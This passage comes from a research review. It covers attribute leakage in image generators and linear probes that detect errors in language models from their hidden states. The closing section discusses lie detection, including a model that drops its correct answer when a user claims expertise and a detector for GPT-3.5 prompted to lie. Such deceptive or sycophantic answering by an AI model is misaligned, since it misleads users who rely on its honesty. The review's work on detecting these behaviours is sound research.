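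With T5 as the encoder, by contrast, their model read a shape's colour from the vector for the shape word. FLUX also uses T5, so the vector for "dog" in "green dog" may well contain some trace of green, and it is safer to conclude only that FLUX does not draw green when it receives that vector alone.

Older models with CLIP encoders mix the meanings of words more visibly. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes passing only the vector for "dog" to Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net and concludes that the meanings of different tokens are entangled.

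*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) reports errors at both stages. When the researchers took a vector for "red" from a prompt where it came after "green" and moved it into a prompt for a red apple, it produced a solid green area. In another picture, attention to the word "bird" fell on a bear's mouth, which came out shaped like a beak. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) proposes a fix for the diffusion stage that limits each colour word to the parts of the image where its object's word is active.

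So in FLUX, the diffusion model probably completes the binding. This fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that diffusion transformers, unlike the U-Nets in the Lens study, can often work without context from the encoder.

### Selected prompts and AI judges

Unlike decoding, patching can establish what caused an error. When replacing only the vector for "zebra" in the encoded prompt changes the image from a zebra crossing back to an animal, the old vector must have caused the error. Generating an image from one token in an otherwise blank prompt is a weaker test, because the diffusion model never receives such a prompt in normal use.

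None of these experiments shows how common leakage is in ordinary use, since the 110 prompts and the SLIM pictures were chosen because the model got them wrong. Almost any change will fix some faulty pictures by luck. Just telling FLUX to keep the two animals distinct improved 35% of the SLIM pairs and made 29% worse. DeLeaker's 55.8% is better compared with that result than with zero.

AI models also did most of the judging. The model Kaplan and colleagues used matched human judgments in 93% of sampled cases on whether a token represented its item, but in only 81% on whether information had crossed between items. The 10.65% figure is therefore approximate.

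Gemini's ratings of leakage had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini and the human annotators usually agreed on whether a picture had improved, but not on how much. In the sample that both rated, Gemini rated 54% of DeLeaker's pictures as major improvements, compared with 14% for the annotators.

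## Classifiers that read truthfulness from hidden states

A language model's wrong answer is harder to spot than a wrong colour in a picture, because it often reads just like a right one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker (the second author) and colleagues used probes to look for signs of error inside the model. They counted every kind of error as a hallucination, including wrong facts, faulty reasoning and biased answers.

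### Building the probe

The researchers gave a model questions with known answers and let it reply freely. They generally marked a reply as correct if the right answer appeared in it before any wrong one. They then took the hidden state of one token at one layer and trained a linear classifier on it:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the labelled replies, and σ is a function that turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The output, *p*, estimates the chance that the reply is correct. The language model does not change.

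The study covered Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic problems, film roles, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Most had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Why the choice of token matters

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue. Many earlier probes read the last token of the reply, by which point the model may be describing something else. Orgad and colleagues instead read the tokens of "Hartford", which they call the exact answer tokens, meaning those that affect whether the answer is correct if changed. The reply becomes wrong if "Hartford" is changed to "New Haven", but not if "iconic" is changed to "old".

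They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral model:

| What the detector reads | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using only the model's outputs | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
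| Probe on the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second row is important for interpreting the others. At the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, the probe already predicts fairly well whether the answer will be right. Some of the signal must therefore be about the question, such as how hard it is or how familiar its subject is.

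The improvement was smaller on TriviaQA, where moving the probe to the exact answer token raised AUC only from 0.81 to 0.83 for the instruction-tuned Llama model and from 0.83 to 0.84 for the base Mistral model. For the Mistral model, the lowest probability among the answer's tokens did slightly better than the probe, at 0.85, and needed no training. A probe seems most useful when a model's output probabilities are a poor guide to its errors.

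The way the researchers found the exact answer may also be flawed. For open-ended questions, they searched the reply for the known right answer and asked a language model to extract an answer only if the search failed. So right and wrong answers tended to go through different procedures, which could have left small differences for the probe to pick up. In a separate trial on 1,000 TriviaQA examples, the four models could extract the answer from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time, so the method does not depend on having an answer key.

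WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, but a model may choose the designer because it associates developers with men. The probe's AUC of 0.92 means that it separated the model's right choices from its wrong ones well on this dataset, not that the model became less biased. The figure covers both sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it, so it does not measure how well the probe detects stereotyping specifically.

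### Moving a probe to another task

A probe trained on trivia would be much more useful if it also caught mistakes in arithmetic. To test whether probes generalize across tasks, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and applied it to the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, but little better than a simple baseline, the lowest output score among the exact answer tokens. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. The researchers concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth" rather than a universal one.

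The subtraction is a good test of usefulness, because a transferred probe is useful only if it does better than the output scores. It is weaker evidence about what the model encodes, because the output scores are computed from hidden states, and a general internal signal could exist and also shape the outputs.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) make the best-known case for a shared signal in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found that true and false statements separated along a straight line, or direction, in the space of hidden states. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction from statements that one is smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated in the same direction, which suggests that larger models have a more general representation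 of truth. Marks and Tegmark also made a model treat false statements as true by altering hidden states along such directions.

However, their statements were written in advance and deliberately easy, while Orgad and colleagues tested replies the models produced themselves. A model may clearly represent whether a sentence about Paris is true but have no comparable signal for whether its own guess at an obscure trivia question is correct.

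Truth probes can misclassify even simple statements when they contain "not". Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this with two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and one that reverses for negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can learn the one that reverses. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two changes from layer to layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified nearly all the negated ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both. The two-direction pattern may therefore be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of it.

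Two later studies seem to disagree about whether more varied training solves the problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on models' own answers to questions from seven datasets. Probes trained on one set of general factual questions also worked on others, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer. A probe trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than one trained on that dataset.

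*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a single probe trained on every kind of data worked on all of them. It concludes that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer.

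The results are compatible because Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of data they tested it on, while the six-dataset probe was tested on a kind missing from its training. When Azizian and colleagues included all seven datasets in training, their probe came close to the specialised ones. A general direction may well exist, but researchers cannot yet rely on finding it without examples of the errors they want to catch.

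### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues also examined how a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the results into types. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the model names Connecticut's capital as follows:

- New Haven: 20 times
- Bridgeport: 4 times
- Hartford: 3 times
- Stamford: 3 times

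This is a "consistently incorrect" case because one wrong answer makes up at least half the sample, and it falls into the subtype where the right answer appears at least once. If Hartford and New Haven had appeared 14 and 12 times, it would have been a "two competing" case, where each answer appears at least five times and the counts differ by no more than five. With more than ten different answers, it would have been a "many answers" case. The remaining types are "consistently correct" and "refuses to answer".

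A majority vote would choose New Haven, and a random pick would be right only one time in ten. The probe instead scores the hidden state at the exact answer token of each reply and selects the reply with the highest score, regardless of how often its answer occurs. If a reply with "Hartford" scores 0.7 and no other reply scores above 0.4, the probe selects Hartford. It can only select an answer that the model produced in at least one reply.

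The table shows how often each way of choosing an answer gave the right one on TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Mistral model. "Single answer" means the model always took the most likely next token.

| Questions | Single answer | Random pick | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right answers | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, right one appears | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
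| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, right one appears | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

Orgad and colleagues highlight gains of 30 to 40 points over a random pick in some categories. But sorting questions into these categories requires knowing the right answer, so a user could not tell in advance which questions would benefit. Where the model was mostly right, the probe often picked a wrong answer when a majority vote would have picked the right one. The gain over a single answer was 8 points across all TriviaQA questions, 15 on arithmetic and only 2 on WinoBias. With the basic Mistral model, the probe did no better on TriviaQA than a single answer.

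The researchers present this selection method as a "diagnostic tool" for comparing a model's internal states with its outputs, not as a remedy for errors. They still advise considering it for consistently incorrect answers, along with looking facts up in an external source.

A developer would need to recognise the type of error to apply such advice. The researchers trained further probes to predict it from the hidden states of a single reply. On TriviaQA, AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those it consistently answered incorrectly. Consistent errors are more worrying because a model that repeats the same mistake looks confident, and sampling it again will not expose the problem.

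### Whether the model "knows" the answer

A model may not use the information that a probe finds, so a successful probe does not establish what the study's title suggests, that the model knows the right answer and fails to give it. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes an experiment in which probes could predict a property from a model's internal vectors even though that property was useless for the model's task.

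The probe can choose among answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty alone cannot explain why Hartford scores higher than New Haven. Hartford could still score higher because the probe has learned that right answers tend to be more famous names, or to be more specific.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made the idea more precise. It defines knowledge of a question as the share of all possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which a scoring method puts the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states does better than any score based on its outputs.

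One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly. When the researchers asked the model to judge each answer, its judgements ranked five correctly, and a probe ranked all eight correctly.

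Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat the best output-based score by an average of 40% in relative terms, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe scored the right answer higher than every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence for hidden knowledge, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned from labelled answers to the same four kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or married a given person, whereas the output-based scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues also tried only three of these scores, so a better one might narrow the gap. In practice, using the probe to choose from 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

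*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* looks at where a probe's signal comes from. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's prediction for the answer changed. It changed for some answers but hardly moved for others. In the second group, the prediction stayed much the same even when the researchers gave the model only its answer, without the question.

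The signals that depended on the question were more common for popular subjects and for questions the model tended to get right. For obscure subjects, the probe more often relied on the answer alone. That is hard to call knowledge of the fact, because whether "Columbia" is correct depends on the question. The probe may be detecting something closer to how plausible or fluent the answer is. These interventions also show only which signals the probe uses, and don't establish whether the model uses them to generate text.

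If a model had special access to its own reliability, its hidden states should predict its errors better than another model's would. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which Belinkov co-authored, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On the complete test sets, a probe on another model's hidden states usually did as well as a probe on the model's own. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of the questions, so signs that one would fail also predicted the other's failures.

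When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the average advantage on two trivia datasets was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC. These probes never saw an answer, so the result does not explain the stronger signal at the exact answer tokens. It suggests that much of what a probe reads before the answer is general information about the question, which any capable model would represent.

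Ashuach and colleagues also cite a less favourable result by Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal states can look the same when it retrieves the wrong fact as when it retrieves the right one. That would help explain why consistently incorrect answers are hard to recognise.

There is some evidence that models use these signals. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model classified simple statements. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states along truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised the model's preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly lowered it. The effects mostly strengthened preferences the model already had and rarely corrected a mistake.

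A truth signal can also develop without any training aimed at truthfulness. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model learned to separate the two because this helped it predict what came next. It is therefore safer to say that the hidden states contain information that helps identify the right answer than to say that the model knows it.

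### Errors, lies and practical use

The labels used to train these probes record only whether an answer was right. A model can be wrong because it never learned the fact, so an error signal is not evidence of lying. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement made despite "knowing" the truth in some demonstrable sense, and even that definition does not require an intention to deceive.

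Ying and colleagues tested the difference directly, using cases in which Llama 3.3 70B first answered a question without user pressure, then switched to a user's preferred answer after the user claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary truth and falsehood barely beat chance at detecting these switches, with an AUC of about 0.55. Some switches may not be lies, since a stated expert opinion can be a reason to reconsider. Still, the result suggests that probes trained to detect errors shouldn't be relied on to detect lies.

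Long replies are also difficult because a biography or summary can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and each needs its own exact answer tokens and label. Orgad and colleagues left open-ended writing to later work and suggested starting with the most important names in a summary. Unlike a single score for the whole text, their method can point to a particular claim.

Probes need access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot run them on closed models. *How to Catch an AI Liar* describes a detector that does not need this access. After a suspected lie, the user asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the detector classifies the answers. It was trained on GPT-3.5 prompted to lie, and it also worked on other models. It is meant to detect lies rather than honest mistakes.
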